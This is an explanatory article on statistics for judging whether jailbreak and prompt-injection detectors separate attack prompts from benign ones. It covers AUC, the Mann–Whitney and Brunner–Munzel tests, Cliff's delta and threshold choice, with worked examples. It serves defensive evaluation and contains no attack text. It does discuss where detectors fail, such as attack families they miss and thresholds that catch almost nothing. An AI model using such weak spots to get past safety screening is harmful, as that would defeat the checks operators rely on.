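# AUC, bootstrap confidence intervals and Cliff's delta for testing whether a safety score separates attack prompts from benign ones

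## Safety scores and the question of separation

A safety score is a number that a detector assigns to a prompt sent to a large language model, with higher values meant to indicate a likelier attack. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks, which try to get a model past its safety training, and prompt injections, which try to replace the instructions the model should be following, often through text in an email or web page the model reads for a user. A score is useful only if it separates attacks from ordinary requests, meaning that attacks tend to score higher. Researchers usually summarise separation with the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), which is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random ordinary request, with ties counted as half. Cliff's delta expresses the same comparison on a scale from −1 to 1. The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for either statistic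 by recomputing it on many samples drawn with replacement from the data.

Three kinds of score recur in the literature. A trained classifier, typically a small language model fine-tuned on labelled prompts, estimates the probability that a prompt is an attack. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, the numbers the model produces as it processes the prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) takes these activations from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so it requires no examples of attacks.

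The perplexity filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses the logarithm of perplexity. For a prompt of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the score is

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

which is high when the text is gibberish, as some machine-generated attack strings are. A variant computes the same quantity over short windows of the prompt, so that a long stretch of normal prose cannot dilute a strange passage. Log perplexity has no upper bound, while a classifier's probability stops at 1, so the raw values of the two scores cannot be compared. AUC and Cliff's delta get round this because they use only the order of the scores.

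### Labels and orientation

Testing a safety score requires a set of attack prompts, labeled as jailbreaks or prompt injections, and a set of benign prompts, labeled as ordinary requests. The attack prompts form the positive class and the benign prompts form the negative class. Each label describes the prompt, regardless of how the model responds. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on four chat models and interpreted their detection rates as shares of attack prompts caught, without claiming that harmful outputs were prevented. This caution was justified because, in a manual check, only 3 of 40 completions that an automated judge had marked as harmful met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

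Studies also differ in what they include in the positive class. Fomin counts plain harmful requests, with no trick in the wording, as malicious alongside jailbreaks and injections. A score that responds to trickery would not be expected to rank those requests high. The 2023 perplexity filter is an extreme case, since its threshold is the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset, so it cannot flag any of them.

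Benign prompts vary at least as much. Hard benign prompts are harmless but resemble attacks in wording or topic; an example is a question about how prompt injection works. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, includes 1,472 of them. One detector had an F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct) above 0.98 on ordinary held-out data, but flagged roughly a third of the hard benign prompts taken from public corpora. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), whose scores track an entropy measure inside the model, also reports that separation fell when routine assistant requests were replaced with benign prompts from JailbreakBench, many of them worded close to the safety boundary. *TERM* (2026) compared several benign datasets and concluded that strong separation from one does not imply equally strong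 separation from another. A reported AUC is therefore incomplete unless the benign dataset is identified.

A score's orientation is whether higher values indicate an attack or a benign prompt. Below, a higher score means an attack is more likely, but published detectors do not all follow this convention. *PIShield* (2025) flags a prompt when its own score is above the threshold, but when it runs PromptGuard, a popular lightweight classifier, it flags scores below the threshold. *PromptShield* (2025) also evaluates PromptGuard, but flags scores above 0.5. Presumably the two papers use different outputs of the same classifier, with *PIShield* using the probability of "benign" and *PromptShield* the probability of "attack".

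Reading a score backwards turns an AUC of 0.90 into 0.10 and reverses the sign of Cliff's delta, so an AUC far below 0.5 is a reason to check the score's orientation first. An AUC this low can also occur when the orientation is correct. Tehabsim and colleagues found an AUC of 0.090 for one detector on one kind of attack under Llama-3, while the same detector averaged 0.930 over twelve kinds of attack under another model, Vicuna. Analysts need to choose the orientation before the test, because picking whichever direction looks better will show some separation even in pure noise.

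### Thresholds and the two rates

To act on a score, an operator picks a threshold $t$ and flags every prompt that scores above it. Two rates describe the result:

$$\text{TPR}(t) = \frac{\text{attack prompts scoring above } t}{\text{all attack prompts}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(t) = \frac{\text{benign prompts scoring above } t}{\text{all benign prompts}}.$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is also called sensitivity, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is one minus specificity (Flach, 2016, *ROC Analysis*).

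To see how AUC and Cliff's delta move together, suppose ten attack prompts score 0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.17, and ten benign prompts score 0.77, 0.52, 0.41, 0.33, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | TPR | Benign prompts flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
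| 0.50 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 0.15 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 6 of 10 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flagged prompts, so neither rate can fall, but the two don't always rise together. Moving from 0.55 to 0.50 adds one false alarm and catches no more attacks, while moving from 0.50 to 0.35 adds one false alarm and catches two more attacks. Real detectors also involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. When Fomin raised the threshold of a linear probe from 0.5 to 0.9, the FPR fell from 6.8% to 3.7%, but the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 71.2% to 59.5%, and the share of injections caught in outside content fell from 66.7% to 53.1%.

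The operating point is the threshold in use, and people usually state it by its FPR. There is no special reason to use the default of 0.5, even for a score that looks like a probability. *PromptShield* found that PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks at that default and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless use, which the paper considers too many false alarms for any model provider to accept.

A more deliberate method starts from a false-positive budget $\alpha$, say 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues score a set of benign calibration prompts and place the threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of those scores. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, about ten score above the threshold. The procedure needs no attack prompts, but the budget holds only for benign prompts like the ones used to set the threshold. With its threshold set for 5% on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, the detector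 MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the model.

Some detectors have no adjustable threshold. A language model that acts as a judge and returns only a verdict has one fixed TPR and FPR for each wording of its instructions. Fomin tested four wordings on prompts with hidden injections, and the results ranged from 11% of attacks caught at an FPR of 1.4% to 93% at an FPR of 18.9%.

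### Four questions that one number cannot answer

Readers often have to rely on a single AUC in a results table to answer four questions that each need a different method: whether attack and benign prompts score differently at all, how large the difference is, how certain it is, and whether the detector will work at a threshold that an operator could tolerate.

Whether there is any difference is a matter for a hypothesis test, most naturally the Mann–Whitney test. Its statistic $U$ counts the attack–benign pairs in which the attack scores higher, and dividing $U$ by the number of pairs gives the AUC. If $m$ attack prompts and $n$ benign prompts really come from the same score distribution, and the prompts are independent with no ties, the AUC varies around 0.5 with standard error

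$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

With 50,000 prompts in each class, the standard error of the AUC under the null hypothesis is about 0.002, so an AUC of 0.51, which is useless in practice, would be more than five standard errors above chance. With ten prompts in each class, the standard error is about 0.13, and an AUC of 0.70 would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the size of the test set, and test sets in this field can be very large; Fomin's has about 105,000 prompts. The test can also miss a difference that is obvious in a histogram. For example, if half the attacks scored above every benign prompt and half below, the AUC would be exactly 0.5.

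AUC and Cliff's delta measure the size of the difference between the two groups' scores, and neither grows merely because more prompts of the same kind are added. Work on prompt detection mostly reports AUC. Cliff's delta is used in other evaluations of language models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses it in an audit of brand recommendations, and *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses it to compare scores between tiers of models. Reporting it beside AUC for a prompt detector does not appear to be established practice. Either number can be computed from the other, so reporting both can make the results easier to read but adds no evidence.

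The bootstrap can supply confidence intervals to show the uncertainty in both AUC and Cliff's delta. An interval can also be used to decide whether there is a difference. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* counts a difference only if the 95% interval for Cliff's delta excludes zero. This is more informative than a p-value alone because the interval also shows how large the difference could plausibly be.

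*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses several of these tools, though its scores rate whether a jailbreak succeeded rather than whether a prompt is an attack. It reports AUC as a measure of effect size and uses 2,000 bootstrap resamples to get an interval and a p-value for the gap between two scoring methods. On one dataset, the gap over the strongest continuous rival was too small for the bootstrap to confirm, and the paper claims only that the two are statistically comparable. On the same dataset, the proposed method kept an F1 between 0.81 and 0.92 at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.75, while the F1 of two rivals collapsed above 0.5 because most of their scores were close to zero. AUC cannot detect this problem, because squeezing all the scores towards zero leaves their order unchanged.

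Whether a detector will work in deployment depends on its TPR at a stated FPR, with the FPR measured on benign prompts that resemble the expected traffic. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) separates a ranking view, in which attacks should score above benign prompts across thresholds, from a deployment view, in which the detector must allow or block each prompt under a limit on false alarms. A detector can do well on one and fail on the other. Tehabsim and colleagues report that MTK reached an AUC of 0.918 on one kind of attack under Llama-3 but caught 0.2% of those attacks when its threshold was reset on real users' prompts to allow 5% false alarms.

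### Subgroups, attack families and mixed sources

That last result concerned a single attack family, a set of attack prompts produced by the same method. Attack families are one kind of subgroup, and test data can also be divided by source, language or topic. Subgroups matter because a score can be excellent on one and useless on another. Windowed perplexity reached an AUC of 1.000 on a family built around odd-looking suffixes under three of the four models that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, but its mean AUC over all twelve families was below 0.60 under all four.

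Researchers have some choice in how finely they divide attacks. The four families in Fomin's benchmark (harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information) each cover many methods. Shire and Kim sort injections into six subtypes with rules applied in a fixed order, so a prompt with features of two subtypes is classified by whichever rule comes first. Two annotators who independently labelled 150 of the prompts agreed on about 81% of them. That agreement is good enough for diagnosis, but a small gap between two subtypes could come from how the prompts were sorted.

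Hardly any public dataset can serve as a test set on its own. Many contain only one class. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main evaluation, six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A dataset of only attacks gives a true positive rate but no false positive rate, so an evaluator has to find benign prompts elsewhere.

Coverage is another reason to combine sources. Shire and Kim drew attacks from three public datasets (8,423, 676 and 126 prompts) and added template-based ones, largely because labelled examples of two subtypes were scarce. Their benign prompts come mainly from four other corpora. Akinrele and Gowda preferred public data to writing their own prompts because it makes results easier to compare with earlier work and reduces the influence of the researchers' own ideas about how attacks are phrased.

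Merging the datasets makes source and label hard to tell apart. Only four of Fomin's 17 datasets have a malicious share between 30% and 50%; in each of the others, at least 90% of the prompts belong to one class. The published class counts imply that about 98% of attack–benign pairs in the merged benchmark contain prompts from different datasets.

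## How AUC is computed and what it means

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate (TPR) against the false-positive rate (FPR) as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. It can also be computed by counting attack–benign pairs. To see that both methods give the same value, suppose four attack prompts score 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and five benign prompts score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60.

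### Drawing the curve

With the threshold above 0.90, the detector flags nothing, so both rates are zero and the curve starts in the bottom-left corner. As the threshold drops past each score, an attack prompt adds 1/4 to the TPR and moves the curve up, while a benign prompt adds 1/5 to the FPR and moves it right. One prompt of each kind scores 0.30, so the curve moves diagonally there.

| Score passed | Prompt | FPR | TPR |
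|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | attack | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | attack | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | benign | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | attack | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | benign | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | one of each | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | benign | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | benign | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The area is the sum of vertical strips. From an FPR of 0 to 0.2, the curve has height 0.50, which contributes 0.10. From 0.2 to 0.4, the height is 0.75, which contributes 0.15. From 0.4 to 0.6, the curve slopes from 0.75 up to 1.00, so its average height is 0.875 and the strip contributes 0.175. From 0.6 to 1, the height is 1.00, which contributes 0.40. The total is 0.825.

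If a score separates attack prompts from benign ones perfectly, the curve runs straight up the left side and then along the top, so the area is 1. A score unrelated to the labels gives a curve close to the diagonal and an area of about 0.5.

### Why the area counts pairs

The same plot can be divided into four rows, one for each attack prompt, and five columns, one for each benign prompt. Each of the 20 cells has equal area and represents one pair of prompts. A cell lies under the curve exactly when its attack prompt scores higher than its benign prompt, because the curve rises past that row before it crosses that column. If the two scores tie, the curve cuts the cell in half.

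| Attack score | Benign prompts beaten | Ties | Losses | Share won (ties half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Total | 16 | 1 | 3 | 16.5/20 = 0.825 |

For $m$ attack scores $a_i$ and $n$ benign scores $b_j$, the general formula is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h(a_i,b_j), \qquad h(a,b)=\begin{cases}1 & a>b\\ \tfrac12 & a=b\\ 0 & a<b.\end{cases}$$

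The double sum, 16.5 here, is the Mann–Whitney statistic $U$. Software rarely compares every pair, since 50,000 prompts in each class would make 2.5 billion pairs. Instead, it ranks all the scores together and gives tied scores their average rank. In the example, the attacks have ranks 3.5, 6, 8 and 9, which add up to 26.5. The smallest possible rank sum for $m = 4$ attacks is $m(m+1)/2 = 10$, and subtracting it gives $U = 16.5$.

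Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this identity to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They trace the pairwise interpretation to Green and Swets, who showed that the area equals the proportion of correct answers when an observer must pick which of two stimuli contains a signal. They credit Bamber (1975), in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, with connecting the area to the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney statistic. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. Counting pairs gave 0.893, as did measuring the area under the ROC curve with its points joined by straight lines.

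AUC is also the average of the last column of the table, the share of benign prompts that each attack outscores, so it doesn't show how much the attacks differ. In the example, two attacks outscore every benign prompt, while the attack at 0.30 outscores no more than half of them. The AUC would still be 0.825 if each of the four attacks outscored 82.5% of benign prompts.

The AUC of 0.825 measures how well the score ranks pairs of one attack and one benign prompt, whereas a detector in use sees prompts one at a time. It is not the share of prompts the detector classifies correctly, which depends on the threshold and is seven out of nine at 0.45. It is also not the chance that a flagged prompt is an attack. The example's 20 pairs come from only nine prompts, so they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence, and estimating the uncertainty of an AUC requires methods that account for this.

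### Rescaling the score and changing the mix

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. Perplexity and its logarithm have the same AUC, and so do a classifier's probability and its log-odds. A comparison of averages can change under such a transformation. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel’s instead of Mann-Whitney’s U test*, gives an invented example with two groups of 10,000 patients, whose improvement falls into four categories coded 1 to 4. A t-test finds no difference between the groups (p > 0.999). Changing the lowest category's code from 1 to 0 preserves the order of the categories, but the t-test then gives p = 0.005. The Mann–Whitney result is the same under both codings.

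Because of this invariance, AUC does not measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of an attack. A transformation that merges different scores can still change AUC. For example, capping every score in the example at 0.50 creates new ties and lowers AUC to 0.80. The transformation must also be the same for every prompt, because rescaling each dataset separately can change the order of prompts from different datasets. In some merged benchmarks, nearly all the pairs consist of prompts from different datasets.

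AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of attacks to benign prompts either, as long as each class keeps the same distribution of scores. Suppose each of the five benign scores occurs 100 times, so there are four attacks and 500 benign prompts. The numbers of wins, ties and losses all grow a hundredfold, so the AUC is 1,650 out of 2,000, which is still 0.825.

The share of flags that are correct does change. In the original set, a threshold of 0.45 flags three attacks and one benign prompt, so 75% of flags are correct. In the enlarged set, it flags three attacks and 100 benign prompts, so about 3% are correct. Hanley and McNeil consider it a strength that AUC separates a test's power to discriminate from decisions that depend on the real mix of cases and the consequences of each kind of error. But an operator also needs to know what share of flags will be correct, which AUC doesn't measure.

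Adding benign prompts to a test set can change AUC, because the new prompts usually come from a new source and their scores may be distributed differently. The change in the ratio of benign to attack prompts does not itself affect AUC.

### Ties and yes-or-no detectors

Counting a tie as half a win gives the same result, on average, as breaking the tie with a coin toss. It also gives a detector that assigns every prompt the same score an AUC of 0.5, as it should, whereas counting only outright wins would give it 0. In the nine-prompt example, treating the single tie as a loss gives 0.80 and treating it as a win gives 0.85. Code that sorts the prompts and ignores ties can produce either figure, depending on the order of the prompts in the file.

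Ties matter more when the score is coarse. Of the 2,958 pairs of scans in Hanley and McNeil's illustration, 310 are ties. A smooth curve, fitted on the assumption that the reader's underlying suspicion follows two normal distributions, has an area of 0.911 instead of 0.893. Hanley and McNeil attribute the gap to the coarseness of the five-point scale. Reducing the ratings to a yes for "probably abnormal" or worse and a no for the rest lowers the area to 0.819.

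A yes-or-no detector has only one point on the ROC plot between the two corners. Joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2},$$

which is the average of the TPR and the share of benign prompts the detector leaves alone. If the detector in the example returned only a verdict at a threshold of 0.45, its TPR would be 0.75, its FPR 0.20 and its AUC 0.775. With the threshold at 0.55 the AUC would be 0.65. The underlying score is the same in both cases, so the "AUC" of a verdict partly measures where somebody put the threshold.

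This affects comparisons with language models that act as judges. The strictest and loosest wordings that Fomin tried have AUCs of 0.55 and 0.87, respectively. Comparing those figures with the AUC of a probe with continuous scores would compare a single point with a whole curve. It is fairer to set the probe's threshold so that its FPR matches the judge's, then compare their TPRs.

The same problem can arise within one method. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* scores responses from 0 to 1 with a rubric that describes five levels, then counts anything above 0.25 as a successful jailbreak. An AUC computed from the scores would be a different quantity from one computed from the labels, so a results table needs to make clear which one it contains.

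### AUC at 0.5 and below

An AUC below 0.5 means that the attack prompt scores lower than the benign one in more pairs than it scores higher. Unless the score has been read backwards, the usual explanations are chance and a real reversal, in which the detector responds to some feature that these attacks have less of than benign prompts do. With four attacks and five benign prompts, the standard error of AUC for a score with no information is about 0.20, so chance could easily produce an AUC of 0.35. The AUC of 0.090 that Tehabsim and colleagues found for one attack family is far enough from 0.5 to suggest a reversal.

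The AUC can be exactly 0.5 even when attack and benign scores have very different distributions, as in the earlier case of attacks that score at both extremes. For example, the AUC is 0.5 if all benign prompts score between 0.40 and 0.60, while two of four attacks score below 0.10 and the other two score above 0.90. A perplexity score could behave like this if one attack family consisted of gibberish and another of unusually smooth, repetitive text.

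The AUC alone doesn't show the shape of the ROC curve, which rises to a TPR of 0.50 at an FPR of zero, stays flat across the plot, and rises again at the right-hand edge. A threshold of 0.70 would catch half the attacks with no false alarms, and the resulting verdicts would have an AUC of 0.75, higher than the original score's. A new score that measured distance from the benign average would separate the classes perfectly in these data, but anyone who chose it after seeing them would have to test it on new prompts.

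Less extreme differences in spread have the same effect. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (Grendár, 2025) simulated drawing 1,000 values from each of two normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The average AUC over 10,000 repetitions was 0.500007. In Karch's example with the four categories of improvement, each group has the higher category in about 36% of pairs and the rest are ties, yet the treated patients are more concentrated in the two middle categories.

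### What the Mann–Whitney test assumes

The null hypothesis of the Mann–Whitney test is that attack and benign scores come from the same distribution. If that is true and the prompts are independent, any four of the nine prompts were equally likely to be the attacks. Of the 126 ways to choose four prompts from nine, 16 give an AUC at least as far from 0.5 as the observed 0.825, so the two-sided p-value is 16/126, or about 0.13. For larger samples, software uses a normal approximation instead of counting every combination.

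The hypothesis that AUC = 0.5 is weaker than the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal. Equal distributions imply an AUC of 0.5, but the distributions in the examples above are plainly unequal and also give 0.5. Authors often treat the two hypotheses as the same. *How do my distributions differ* states the null as an equal chance that a score from either group is higher than a score from the other, and says that the test requires no assumptions. That is true only when the null is that the distributions are equal.

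Drawing on *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test* (Fay and Proschan, 2010), Karch distinguishes three null hypotheses that people use the test for: the two groups have equal distributions, they have equal medians, or, in a random pair with one observation from each group, either observation is equally likely to be higher. For equal distributions, the p-value is valid whenever the observations are independent. For the other two, it is valid only if the distributions are identical whenever the null hypothesis is true.

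The test is most misleading when read as a comparison of medians. Karch simulated two distributions that both had a median of 0.5 and found that the rejection rate rose towards 100% as the samples grew. This happened because a random value from the second distribution is larger than one from the first 56% of the time. The test correctly detected that the AUC was not 0.5, but a researcher who reported a difference in medians would have been wrong.

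Grendár argues that textbooks state the wrong null hypothesis and that the test is really a test of AUC = 0.5. The argument rests on Van Dantzig's 1951 proof that, as samples grow, the test becomes certain to detect any departure of AUC from 0.5. At sufficiently small significance levels, these are the only departures it is certain to detect. The usual p-value can still be wrong for this null, because its standard error assumes equal distributions. For 1,000 values in each group, that standard error is 0.0129, but the standard deviation of AUC in Grendár's simulation was 0.0155. A test at the 5% level would therefore reject about 10% of the time even though the true AUC was 0.5. Grendár derives a different standard error for the restated null to correct this.

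The error persists as the samples grow. Karch compared two normal groups with equal means, a 4:1 ratio of variances and a 2:1 ratio of sizes. The Mann–Whitney test rejected about 9% of the time at every sample size. The large-sample formula gives 9% if the more variable group is the smaller one and about 3% if it is the larger. (Karch's description pairs the greater variance with the larger group, so the labels were probably swapped.) If an evaluator has a few attacks from many families and a large, uniform benign set, the smaller group is likely to be the more variable one, and the test is likely to produce too many false positives.

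### The Brunner–Munzel correction

The Brunner–Munzel test keeps AUC as its measure and estimates the standard error without assuming that the distributions are equal. Its statistic is

$$T = \frac{\text{AUC} - 0.5}{\sqrt{S_A^2/m + S_B^2/n}}.$$

Here $S_A^2$ is the sample variance of the share of benign prompts that each attack outscores, and $S_B^2$ is the sample variance of the share of attacks that outscore each benign prompt, with ties counting half in both. In the running example, the attack shares are 1.00, 1.00, 0.80 and 0.50, and the benign shares are 1.00, 1.00, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.50. Their variances are 0.056 and 0.044, which give a standard error of 0.15 and a $T$ of 2.16. The p-value is about 0.07, from a t-distribution with about six degrees of freedom, a number also computed from the data.

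That is lower than the Mann–Whitney value of 0.13, but this is not a good reason to prefer it. The t-distribution is only an approximation, and nine prompts are too few for it. For groups smaller than ten, Karch recommends a permutation version, which recomputes $T$ for each relabelling of the prompts.

The approximation works well with more data. In Karch's main simulations, the Brunner–Munzel test falsely rejected between 4.90% and 5.16% of the time once the first group had at least 50 members, while the Mann–Whitney test ranged from 3.21% to 10.23% even at the largest sample size. Where both tests were valid, their power differed by only 1.4 percentage points on average, although the Mann–Whitney test was up to 10 points more powerful for skewed data. Detector scores are often skewed, so using the Brunner–Munzel test for its better protection against false rejections may sometimes reduce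 power. The choice of test matters for weak scores and small subgroups, but hardly matters for a detector with an AUC of 0.90 on several hundred prompts, because both tests will reject.

Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem with Compatible Confidence Intervals*, found that the test rejects too often in small samples, most clearly at the strict 0.5% significance level, which an evaluator might adopt when testing many attack families at once. They propose an alternative that adjusts the variance estimate by comparing it with its theoretical maximum. In their simulations, this alternative controlled false rejections better at strict significance levels.

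The Brunner–Munzel statistic also fails when separation is perfect, which detectors sometimes achieve on a single attack family. Every share is then 1, so both variances are zero and $T$ is undefined. The Mann–Whitney enumeration still works. If all four attacks had outscored all five benign prompts, its p-value would have been 2/126, or about 0.016.

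## Cliff's delta and its size labels

Cliff's delta is the share of attack–benign pairs in which the attack scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. For $m$ attack scores $a_i$ and $n$ benign scores $b_j$,

$$\delta = \frac{\#(a_i > b_j) - \#(a_i < b_j)}{mn}.$$

In the nine-prompt example, the attack prompt scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, ties in one and scores lower in three, so delta is (16 − 3)/20 = 0.65. Delta is 1 when every attack prompt outscores every benign prompt, −1 when every benign prompt outscores every attack prompt, and 0 when the attack prompt scores higher in as many pairs as it scores lower.

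Cliff's delta is named after Norman Cliff, a psychologist who built a method for comparing two groups around it in 1993. He did not invent the statistic, and *Monte Carlo Evaluation of Ordinal d with Improved Confidence Interval* (Feng and Cliff, 2004) notes that textbooks of nonparametric statistics had discussed it for years. Cliff promoted it because many psychological measurements establish only an order. A rating of 4 is higher than a rating of 2, but not necessarily twice as high. Detector scores are often like this too, since we don't know whether a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 means as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

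### The identity with AUC

Let $p_>$, $p_=$ and $p_<$ be the shares of pairs that the attack wins, ties and loses. Every pair has one of these outcomes, so the shares add up to 1. AUC counts a tie as half a win, which gives

$$2\,\text{AUC} - 1 = 2\left(p_> + \tfrac12 p_=\right) - \left(p_> + p_= + p_<\right) = p_> - p_< = \delta.$$

The ties cancel, so the identity holds however many there are. In the example, delta is 2 × 0.825 − 1 = 0.65. For a detector that returns only yes or no, delta is TPR − FPR. At a threshold of 0.45, the TPR is 0.75 and the FPR is 0.20, so the verdicts have a delta of 0.55.

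AUC and Cliff's delta have different names in other fields. Rogmann's R package lists Cliff's delta as the "success rate difference" and equates AUC with Vargha and Delaney's A, a measure of how often one group exceeds another. The usual form of the rank-biserial correlation is twice the difference between the two groups' mean ranks, divided by the number of prompts. Here that is 2 × (6.625 − 3.7)/9, or 0.65 again. Metsämuuronen shows that for two groups, delta and A are special cases of Somers' D, a general measure of association between ordered variables.

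Ties do change the result for two close relatives, so an analyst needs to know which formula a program uses.

| Statistic | Formula | Nine-prompt example |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, Vargha and Delaney's A | $p_> + \tfrac12 p_=$ | 0.825 |
| Cliff's delta, rank-biserial correlation | $p_> - p_<$ | 0.65 |
| Common language effect size, original version | $p_>$ | 0.80 |
| Goodman–Kruskal gamma | $(p_> - p_<)/(p_> + p_<)$ | 0.68 |

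Gamma leaves tied pairs out of the denominator, which makes coarse scores seem to separate the two groups better than they do. For the yes-or-no verdicts above, gamma is 0.85 and delta is 0.55.

Because delta = 2 × AUC − 1, a table that gives both delta and AUC reports the same result on two scales. Confidence interval endpoints convert the same way, so an AUC interval from 0.70 to 0.90 becomes a delta interval from 0.40 to 0.80.

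Published intervals don't always match like this, because the usual formulas for the two statistics differ. In *Supplementary Material for the paper Recommendations for Analysing and Meta-Analysing Small Sample*, Kitchenham and Madeyski give an example with six observations per group. Their interval for the equivalent of AUC runs from 0 to 0.83, which converts to a delta between −1 and 0.65. Their interval for delta itself runs from −0.72 to 0.47. Both delta intervals include 0, which means no difference, but Kitchenham and Madeyski warn that the two significance tests can disagree.

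### Reasons to report delta anyway

The main advantage of delta is that zero means no tendency in either direction. An AUC of 0.55 can look respectable to a reader who expects a scale that starts at 0, but the equivalent delta of 0.10 is easy to recognize as weak. Delta's sign also makes reversals easier to see. For example, the AUC of 0.090 that Tehabsim and colleagues found for one attack family becomes a delta of −0.82. Readers from psychology or software engineering may also know delta already but be unfamiliar with ROC curves.

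However, the sign depends on the order of subtraction, which differs between authors. Feng and Cliff make delta positive when the first group scores higher. Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, take the first group as the reference, so their delta is positive when the second group scores higher. Entering the attack scores in the first column of Meissel and Yao's online calculator would give −0.65 for the nine prompts.

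The letter $d$ is also ambiguous, because Feng and Cliff use it for the sample value of delta and most other researchers use it for Cohen's $d$, a difference between means. Writing out "Cliff's delta" prevents a reader from taking "d = 0.65" for Cohen's statistic and inferring an AUC of about 0.68 instead of 0.825.

### Where the size labels come from

Many authors label delta negligible below 0.147, small from 0.147, medium from 0.33 and large from 0.474. These cut-offs equal AUCs of about 0.574, 0.665 and 0.737. The usual citation is Romano and colleagues (2006). An R package by Torchiano has helped spread the labels by returning one with every estimate. Its manual cites Romano for them, while a comment in its code cites Hess and Kromrey (2004).

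Cut-offs as odd as 0.147 and 0.474 suggest a conversion from some other scale, and the source turns out to be Cohen's $d$. This is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and Cohen called values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large. He also tabulated a quantity called $U_1$ for each $d$. If two normal curves have the same spread and the same area, $U_1$ is the part of their combined area that only one of them covers. Walker (2005), in *Bias Affiliated With Two Variants Of Cohen’s d When Determining U1*, gives the formula as

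$$U_1 = \frac{2\Phi(d/2) - 1}{\Phi(d/2)},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Cohen's table lists $U_1$ as 14.7%, 33.0% and 47.4% for his three values of $d$, exactly the cut-offs for delta. Meissel and Yao describe the conversion openly and cite Romano for it: they use the percentage of non-overlap as a "bridge" between the two statistics.

The 0.147 cut-off for delta even matches a rounding error in Cohen's table. The formula gives 14.76% for $d = 0.2$, which rounds to 14.8%, but Cohen has 14.7%, the value a four-figure table of the normal curve would produce. Somebody therefore very likely copied the numbers from Cohen's table.

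But delta is not $U_1$. Suppose both sets of scores are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attack mean is higher by $d\sigma$. The difference between a random attack score and a random benign score is then also normal, with mean $d\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$. The chance that this difference is above zero is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right) - 1.$$

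| Label | Cohen's $d$ | $U_1$, used as the cut-off for delta | Delta that this $d$ really implies | $d$ needed to reach the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.147 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.474 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

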